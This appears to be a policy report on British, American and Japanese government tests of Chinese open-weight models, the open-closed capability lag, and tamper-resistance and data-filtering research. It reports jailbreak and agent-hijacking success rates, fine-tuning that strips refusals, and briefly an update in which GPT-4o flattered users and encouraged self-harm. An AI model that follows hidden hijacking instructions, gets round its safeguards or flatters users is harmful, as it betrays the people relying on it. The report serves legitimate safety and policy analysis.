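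These tests still depend partly on the developers of closed models. To compare GLM-5.2 with the full capabilities of the best American models, CAISI used versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that lack the usual filters and aren't available to the public.

These are the main evaluations that government institutes have published:

| Model | Developer | Model released | Results published |
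|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | DeepSeek | From January 2025 | US, 30 September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 6 November 2025 | US, 12 December 2025 |
| V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | US, 1 May 2026; UK, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 16 June 2026 | US, 17 July 2026; UK, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 16 July 2026, weights due by 27 July | US and UK, 23 July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August 2026 | US, 17 September 2026; Japan, 30 October 2026 |
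| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | October 2026, weights in November | UK, 8 December 2026 |

CAISI usually published its evaluation about a month after a model came out. It took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, 31 for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3, but only seven for Kimi K3.

### The 2025 evaluations

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of the most advanced Chinese models, and CAISI began with DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, summarises a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

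The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The security gap was larger. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, to take control of the agent. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

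CAISI also measured things that have little to do with catastrophic misuse. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His statement is as much a commercial and political message as a safety finding, so the measurements deserve more weight than the language used to present them.

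CAISI next evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, judging it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi and DeepSeek both scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss scored 49.5%. On CVE-Bench, another set, Kimi scored 50.5% and DeepSeek 36.7%, which seems more than a modest improvement. When CAISI asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, Kimi agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. A month after release, Kimi had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age.

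### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

By spring 2026 the Chinese models were much stronger. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. GLM-5.2 followed two months later and was probably the most capable open-weight model yet. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

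These averages hide large differences between subjects, as some of the scores in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report show:

| Test | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing attack code) | – | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
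| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |

The models score almost the same in science and mathematics, partly because they are all close to the maximum. Mythos Preview scores far higher than the others in programming and hacking.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 clearly malicious requests that CAISI wrote, even when testers used public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which required it to write working attack code step by step. Those tasks weren't framed as openly malicious, so an attacker who describes the work neutrally would probably get the same help. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested.

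GLM-5.2 did better in the hijacking tests, where none of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to invent new attacks, the model resisted them for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This resistance is useful to a business planning to let GLM-5.2 read its email, but it doesn't protect the public from someone who runs the model to attack others.

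### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes jointly tested the model after the service launched and published the results on 23 July, before the public could download the weights.

The only detail about access in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a mention of Kimi K3's "hosting setup", which the paper gives as the reason for running a limited set of tests. UK AISI had separately said that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were public. These statements suggest that the institutes used a hosted version, probably through the service that any customer could buy. The assessment doesn't mention Moonshot taking part, so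 there is no good reason to treat this as the kind of cooperation that OpenAI or Anthropic gives.

The institutes may also have had a reason to hold back some tests. Running a private test through a company's service reveals the questions to that company, which could then train future models on them. Testing a downloaded copy of the model avoids this.

#### What the joint test found

ExploitBench contains 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and has to turn the flaw into as powerful an attack as it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, above GLM-5.2's 24%. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the leading American models, which the institutes had not named, averaged 76.2%. The American models reached the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on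 the target, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not reach it on any.

The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. An attack takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each:

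| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Leading American models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success, so Kimi K3's single success matters more than its average of 17 steps. But The Last Ones has a planted route, no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

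Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this work, and its performance was not limited by refusals. Frequent refusals could have put it at a disadvantage, because the American models ran without their filters while Kimi K3 ran as Moonshot served it.

The institutes produced a finding while Moonshot could still have changed its plans to publish the weights. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Moonshot published them afterwards.

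### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open-weight models soon overtook Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI published a finding on 17 September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The paper's own tests, run at Anthropic, showed that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview had done in April. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

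Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open-weight models are dangerous, so its comparison of safeguards needs independent support. Japan has since become the third government to test GLM-5.3's abilities. Its AI Safety Institute found that the model was more than twice as good at writing attack code as the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). This supports the finding of a large jump in ability, but not Anthropic's figures for how easily people can bypass the safeguards.

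In December the British institute compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports similar performance, the first time an open-weight model had reached that level. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, gives the results:

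| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, a small company | 3 of 10 attempts succeeded | 2 of 10 succeeded |
| A harder version of Doing Life | 1 success | Came close, no success |
| Zero Energy | No success | No success |

With so few attempts, a difference of one success could easily be luck, so the results show that the models are close but not which is better. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to jailbreak or alter it. Each successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could break into Zero Energy, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both done it, so the best closed models were still clearly ahead.

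### How to measure a lag in months

The institutes usually express the gap between open and closed models as a capability lag. If an open-weight model released in June performs like a closed one from February, the lag is four months. The British institute treats this lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can run a similar model without restrictions.

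The hard part is deciding when two models perform alike, because each will be better at some things. CAISI borrows a solution from school examinations called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability for every model and a difficulty for every task. Under this approach, the probability *p* that a model with ability θ completes a task with difficulty δ is:

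p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model has an even chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises towards certainty as its ability increases. CAISI finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of completing a task.

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference corresponds to about 14 times the odds of completing a task, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time.

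CAISI converts points into months by finding when American models were at the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI also draws a straight trend line through each country's record-setting models, and the American line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

The British institute uses a simpler method that covers only hacking. For its July estimate, it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then looked for earlier closed models with similar success rates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. From these comparisons, the institute estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

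That range slightly understates how far V4-Pro lags. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best closed models on that test. UK AISI gave its network results less weight because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall on a network either because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

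### Why the estimates differ

The research group Epoch AI published another estimate in October, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). In December, Raschka used a general capability index to calculate a gap of about three months.

| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, on V4 Pro | May 2026 | General ability, China against the US | About 8 months |
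| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The two GLM-5.2 figures come from the release dates of the closed models that CAISI considered similar to it.

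Much of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. CAISI mainly compares countries rather than open and closed models. It counts American open-weight models such as gpt-oss on the American side, so its result would not show whether American companies were closing the gap between open and closed models. Raschka and Epoch AI compared open with closed models, but in different subjects and at different times. Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Epoch AI made its October estimate.

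The choice of benchmarks can change how far behind the frontier a model appears to be. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, but on CAISI's tests it was eight months behind. The difference came mainly from tests of hacking and abstract reasoning and from PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason why Chinese models may do worse at hacking than at other subjects. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model, which means training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of that skill. This explanation is speculative and relies on an accusation, but it fits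 Kimi K3's results. Any such limit did not last long, since Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later, matched Mythos 5 on the British institute's networks.

The choice of release date causes smaller differences. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service about four months after Mythos 5 and published the weights about five months after. The later date is better for judging when people could run the model without restrictions. The closed model's date can be ambiguous too, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before it offered a model of that class to the public.

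#### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

CAISI's figures can support the view that the gap was narrowing or that it was widening. Its estimate of the gap in general ability fell from about eight months for V4 Pro to about six for GLM-5.2, but the gap in test scores grew. In CAISI's report, GLM-5.2 was 36 percentage points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. In the joint test, published six days later, Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2, was 44 points behind the leading American models.

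An open model can stay six months behind closed models and still trail by more points than before if closed models are improving faster. The gap in points shows how much better a defender's closed model is than an attacker's open one. The lag in months is more useful for planning, because it gives a rough date when anyone may be able to download a model with today's best hacking abilities.

In July, UK AISI warned that its estimate of the lag, which was based on past models, could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched a newer Mythos model, and UK AISI said the gap had broadly held. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that during 2027 open-weight models will gain the abilities of the best closed models of late 2026.

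### Weaknesses in CAISI's method

DeepSeek's own results were much more favourable than CAISI's, so readers may suspect that CAISI picked tests that made a Chinese rival look bad. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also used non-public tests, which a developer cannot easily train a model to pass. It reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running V4 Pro properly.

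That is a good answer to the charge of picking results after the fact, but outsiders cannot check a private benchmark for mistakes. CAISI also gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics when it calculated V4 Pro's overall ability. Someone who cared only about programming or science could reasonably calculate a different lag from the same results. Publishing a separate lag for each subject, as CAISI did for hacking in its GLM-5.2 report, makes these differences easier to see.

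The conditions of a test also affect scores. CAISI used a standard agent and the same token limits for all models, which makes the comparison fair but may not show each model's best performance. It acknowledged that its scores on one programming test, SWE-Bench Verified, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in mathematics until CAISI adopted a prompt that Z.ai recommended. The British institute made no special effort to tune the open-weight models in its July study and thought it had slightly underestimated them.

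Kimi K3's overall hacking score is weaker evidence than the others because it came from ExploitBench alone, so the institutes gave it a wider margin of error. They also did not name the strongest American models, which makes it harder for outsiders to check how far behind Kimi K3 was.

CAISI has published results that favour Chinese models, although Lutnick's remarks make suspicion of political bias understandable. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. It also found GLM-5.2 unusually resistant to hijacking for an open-weight model.

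### Which open-weight models the institutes leave out

The main gap is that every open-weight model on NIST's list of CAISI's published evaluations is Chinese. CAISI has tested gpt-oss, but as a comparison for DeepSeek and Kimi. This focus follows from its instructions to evaluate Chinese models, but an attacker can download weights published by Amazon, Nvidia or Meta just as easily.

The tests also cover a narrow range of dangers. The British studies of open-weight models covered only hacking. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 measured whether the model would answer sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. On such a test, a model that gives long but wrong instructions would look more dangerous than one whose instructions are short and correct.

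American testing may also be slowing down. The latest model evaluation on NIST's list is of GLM-5.3, from September. The British institute tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI in July, but published the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own. CAISI was still issuing guidance in late 2026, including a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks, so the Associated Press's report that it no longer published research was too sweeping.

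## Why does a test built for closed models not carry over to open weights?

A developer still controls a closed model after releasing it. If testers find that the model is dangerous, the developer can launch it behind filters, sell it only to vetted customers or withdraw it later. If they find the same danger in an open-weight model, the developer has fewer options, because most of these protections are built into the service that runs the model, not into the weights.

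### One model, released twice

A hypothetical model can break into a small company's network without human help, but its developer has trained it to refuse requests to do so. The developer could either offer the model only as a service or publish its weights.

| Safeguard | Offered as a service | Published as weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work until someone finds a jailbreak, which the developer can then fix | Work until someone trains them away |
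| Filters | Check every request and answer | Work only if whoever runs the model installs them |
| Monitoring | Developer can see how customers use the model | Developer sees nothing on private machines |
| Account bans | Stop a known abuser, at least until they open another account | Impossible, as there are no accounts |
| Staged access | Can last as long as the developer likes | Ends at publication |
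| Patching | Reaches every user | Reaches only people who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends everyone's access | Stops downloads from the developer, but existing copies keep working |

Anthropic has released one model as two services, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, they are identical except that Fable does not respond to prompts about subjects such as security, biology and chemistry. Anthropic could offer Mythos to vetted organisations and Fable to everyone because neither group received the weights. Publishing the weights of either would have given everyone access to both.

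Patching and withdrawal have also worked in practice. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026) contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and a safer replacement can make the old version obsolete sooner. Both measures help with ordinary users, but attackers have good reason to keep the old version.

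Some monitoring is still possible after the weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) suggests watching for misuse of similar closed models and checking altered copies that people post publicly. The framework is joint work by Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation. Developers can also put a hidden identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that common changes, such as fine-tuning or compressing a model, can make these marks undetectable.

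The service is not perfectly safe either. People find jailbreaks, and some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can override their safety training. But the developer of a service can respond to both problems after launch.

### Testing the model an attacker would have

An attacker with a model's weights can train it to be better at hacking, so a test of an open-weight model should include such training. Tests of a closed model with its refusals and filters removed still carry over, but they don't measure what this training adds. OpenAI included the training in its tests of gpt-oss, but few other developers have reported doing so. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only gpt-oss came with results for tampered versions. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

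Testers have to decide how skilled an attacker to assume. Tse and colleagues describe four groups: ordinary users who rely on tools made by others, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and organisations with resources comparable to the original developer's. Testing only what ordinary users could do would be a mistake, because a professional team can alter the model once and post the result for everyone. OpenAI's gpt-oss study left out attackers who could build a comparable model themselves, but they too could share an altered version with people who gain much more from it.

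Testers need the weights for this work because access through the developer's service does not let them change the model freely. The UK AI Security Institute considers full-access audits and careful selection of training data the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 probably could not include altered versions because the institutes appear to have used a hosted copy.

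Even a thorough test gives only an estimate, because testers cannot try every change to a model and someone may find a better method a year after release. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower measured level of ability than a closed one. A developer that runs its closed model as a service can set the limit closer to the point of real danger, since it can add protections later if the limit was wrong.

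### How well do safeguards resist tampering?

A developer that publishes weights can rely only on protections built into the weights. It can train a finished model to resist tampering, or try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

#### Defences added after training

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five with extra defences. It applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, with many settings, and scored the results from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly the model answered harmful requests. It counted only tampered versions that kept at least 90% of the original model's score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that has lost its abilities is little use to an attacker.

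Every model's worst score was above 0.74. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the defended model scored about 18% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. The researchers themselves also applied seven published defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, so a business could remove some protection by accident.

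These scores measure how willingly a model answers, not whether its answers would help someone cause harm. They are good evidence that refusals do not last, but little evidence of how dangerous any of these fairly small models would be.

#### Filtering the training data

Keeping dangerous material out of the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Some learned from all the text, and others from a version without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was about 8% of the main training data. For the final stage of training, a milder filter used a second program to check flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering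 took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models knew much less about the removed subjects and did as well as the others on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) of further training on about 300 million tokens of text about those subjects. Defences added after training had lasted less than a tenth as long.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them. They answered well when a question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, could prevent this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that a model may add little in such cases, because a person who can find the text can also read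 it.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about 30. Restoring the lost knowledge took 13 times as much text as undoing a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

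#### What it costs to undo a filter

The price in dollars matters more to an attacker than these multiples do. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with less than $100 of rented computing. The team, which included researchers from the British institute, also experimented on models that learn patterns in proteins. It removed viral proteins from the training data of models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, then measured how much retraining would restore the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this retraining cost less than $80.

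Retraining costs more for larger models, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model as large as Ergo. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one retraining run of the *Deep Ignorance* model costs about $50. As a rough guide, if the cost grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a run on Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion, would cost about $8,000. A larger model may also need more text, but even ten times that amount would be well within the budget of over $1 million that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

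Besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable text or data and must know how to train a model. These estimates assume the attacker already has both. Most of the relevant data on viral proteins is public, but that may not be true of other dangerous subjects, so restricting access to the data could make a filter much harder to undo.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer can filter out much of virology and still have a useful general model. Hacking is harder to filter out because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, including programming. Filtering is therefore one of the least suitable safeguards for the imagined model, whose main danger is hacking, even though it is the most durable one available.

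### How much danger does the release add?

Publishing a dangerous model may add little risk if everyone already has an equally capable one. Testers can therefore compare the model with what people could use without it, which researchers call a marginal risk assessment. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because OpenAI could do little about the model after publishing it.

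The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. The fairer comparison is with what a criminal can already use, such as older open-weight models, ordinary hacking tools and closed models with their safeguards on. Suppose the imagined model hacks as well as the best closed model. On test scores alone, publishing it adds nothing, but a criminal cannot use the closed model freely because its developer filters requests and bans accounts.

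Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 performed similarly in the British tests. But, as Martin reported, Anthropic restricts access to Mythos so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests, while Moonshot cannot restrict how people use Kimi. Moonshot's release could therefore add to the danger even though a closed model had reached the same level months earlier.

Tse and colleagues would base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that surpasses them would get the most intensive tests and an outside audit, an equal would get standard tests, and a model well below them would get lighter checks. This saves effort on harmless models, but it works badly when the best models improve quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearly weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, yet it matches a model that Anthropic would give only to selected organisations. A fixed level of dangerous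 ability is a safer trigger than distance from the best models. The framework also has fixed limits and recommends suspending the release of any model that crosses one. Under the framework, developers should also review the total effect of successive releases.

### Finishing before publication

If testers run out of time on a closed model, they can continue after launch, and the developer can act on what they find. Once weights are published, the developer cannot fix copies that people already have, even if testers find a problem only a day later. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible.

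Testers should also have the exact weights the developer plans to publish, because the developer cannot correct a late mistake in copies people already have. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

A developer can gain time by releasing a model in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.ai first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered wider access as a service, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.ai could have stopped at any point before publishing the weights. But staging helps only if the developer acts on the results, and researchers at Anthropic later found that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Offering the model as a service also shows only how people use it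 with its protections in place, which poorly predicts what they will do once they can alter it.

Some researchers are looking for ways to release a model that fall between a hosted service and a full download of the weights. A developer could, for example, keep part of the model on its own servers or release it encrypted so that it runs only with the developer's help. Casper and colleagues report that current encryption methods can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, far too few for a frontier model.

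### How long did Mythos Preview's head start last?

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in early April 2026 to give defenders a head start. In July, UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. By that estimate, defenders had from April until sometime between August and November. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made a similar guess in April, telling Platformer that defenders had "something like six months".

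Open-weight models caught up in steps:

| Open-weight model | When | What it could do | Time since early April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Late July | Completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts | Just under 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Mid-August | Built complete attacks without human help | Just over 4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Matched Claude Mythos 5 on the British institute's new networks | About 7 months |

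Kimi K3 arrived slightly ahead of the forecast but was still well behind the best closed models overall. *How good is Mythos?* explains that Mythos Preview was also judged to have finished The Last Ones by completing the full attack in at least one of ten attempts. The date given for GLM-5.3 is its release date, and the weights may have followed later.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the clearest case of an open-weight model catching up. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes Mythos 5 as an update to Mythos Preview with gains in cybersecurity, so a model that matches Mythos 5 should be at least roughly as good as Mythos Preview. By that standard, the head start lasted about seven months, which is the upper end of the forecast.

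Defenders could not use all of that time to look for flaws, because someone has to write each fix and users have to install it. If that takes two months, defenders must find a flaw by June to stay ahead of a model that arrives in August, or by September for one that arrives in November. Withdrawing a service can stop attackers, but it also takes the tool away from defenders. The June export controls did this with the newest model, Mythos 5, which defenders lost for part of the summer, until Anthropic restored access for a group of American organisations.

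In October, software companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise, and cited a report that emergency security teams were under strain. The timing fits the forecast, but it does not show that open-weight models were responsible, because closed models can also find flaws and defenders who search their own software also produce disclosures.

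*Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, an earlier article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, asked how many software flaws people could fix in a few months and which would never get fixed. Large companies that received Mythos Preview could repair important software quickly, but a small business running an old system may never install the repair. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* predicts that defenders will have the advantage in the long term because flaws will become easy to find. Even if that is right, old systems that nobody updates will remain exposed to every later open-weight model.

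### What outsiders can do with open weights

Publishing the weights also makes some kinds of testing much easier. Outsiders can check a developer's claims on their own machines, study the model's internals and simulate realistic attacks. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 models with the same method because they had the weights. With a closed model, outsiders can usually study only the inputs and outputs, and the developer may change or retire the version they tested.

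A fixed set of weights lets a second team repeat an experiment years later or apply a method that did not exist at release. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the filter's effects. Maiwald and colleagues withheld theirs because they thought the models and the retraining code could help someone misuse the technique. Both decisions are reasonable, and they show that openness can both help and harm safety research.

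Defenders benefit in other ways too. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own computers and search its private code for flaws without sending that code to another company. It can also keep using the model if a developer or government withdraws a closed one.

Outside testing works best for faults that users want to fix, such as bias or a tendency to obey instructions hidden in an email. A business that learns of such a fault can retrain its copy or switch to another model. Outside testing works less well for misuse, because an attacker has no reason to repair a dangerous model. Outsiders also rarely have the training data, so they cannot fully check how a model acquired an ability. According to Casper and colleagues, some major open-weight developers do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and some put legal or technical obstacles in their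 way.

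## What does the law require of open-weight developers, and what changes are proposed?

Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the main international safety pledges, but laws can bind companies that have not signed. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law covering the most powerful general-purpose models. Developers of these models must meet each law's main safety duties even if they make the weights public. However, all three laws rely heavily on the amount of computing used in training to decide which models are powerful enough to be covered, and some strong open-weight models have needed surprisingly little.

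### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A developer that puts such a model on the European market must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the documentation or the information for other companies, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must publish the weights and describe how the model is built and used, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Licences that forbid commercial use or cap the number of users do not meet this condition under the European Commission's guidelines, so some open-weight models are not exempt.

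The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Publishing the weights can replace some paperwork, since outsiders can examine the model, but it does not make a dangerous model safer. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them (including by attacking them as an adversary would), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

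The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating that number is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which keeps N low. DeepSeek reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training V3 therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, although R1 was one of the first Chinese models that CAISI chose to evaluate. A model using 50 billion parameters per token would cross the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens.

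The threshold only creates a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below it if the model's abilities justify doing so, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is not dangerous. This flexibility matters for open-weight models because their developers have often been good at getting better performance from less computing power.

#### Outside evaluation under the Code of Practice

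Developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025. As well as running their own tests, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any systemic-risk model. They can skip the independent tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The evaluators can be private organisations, so the Code does not guarantee that a government institute tests the model.

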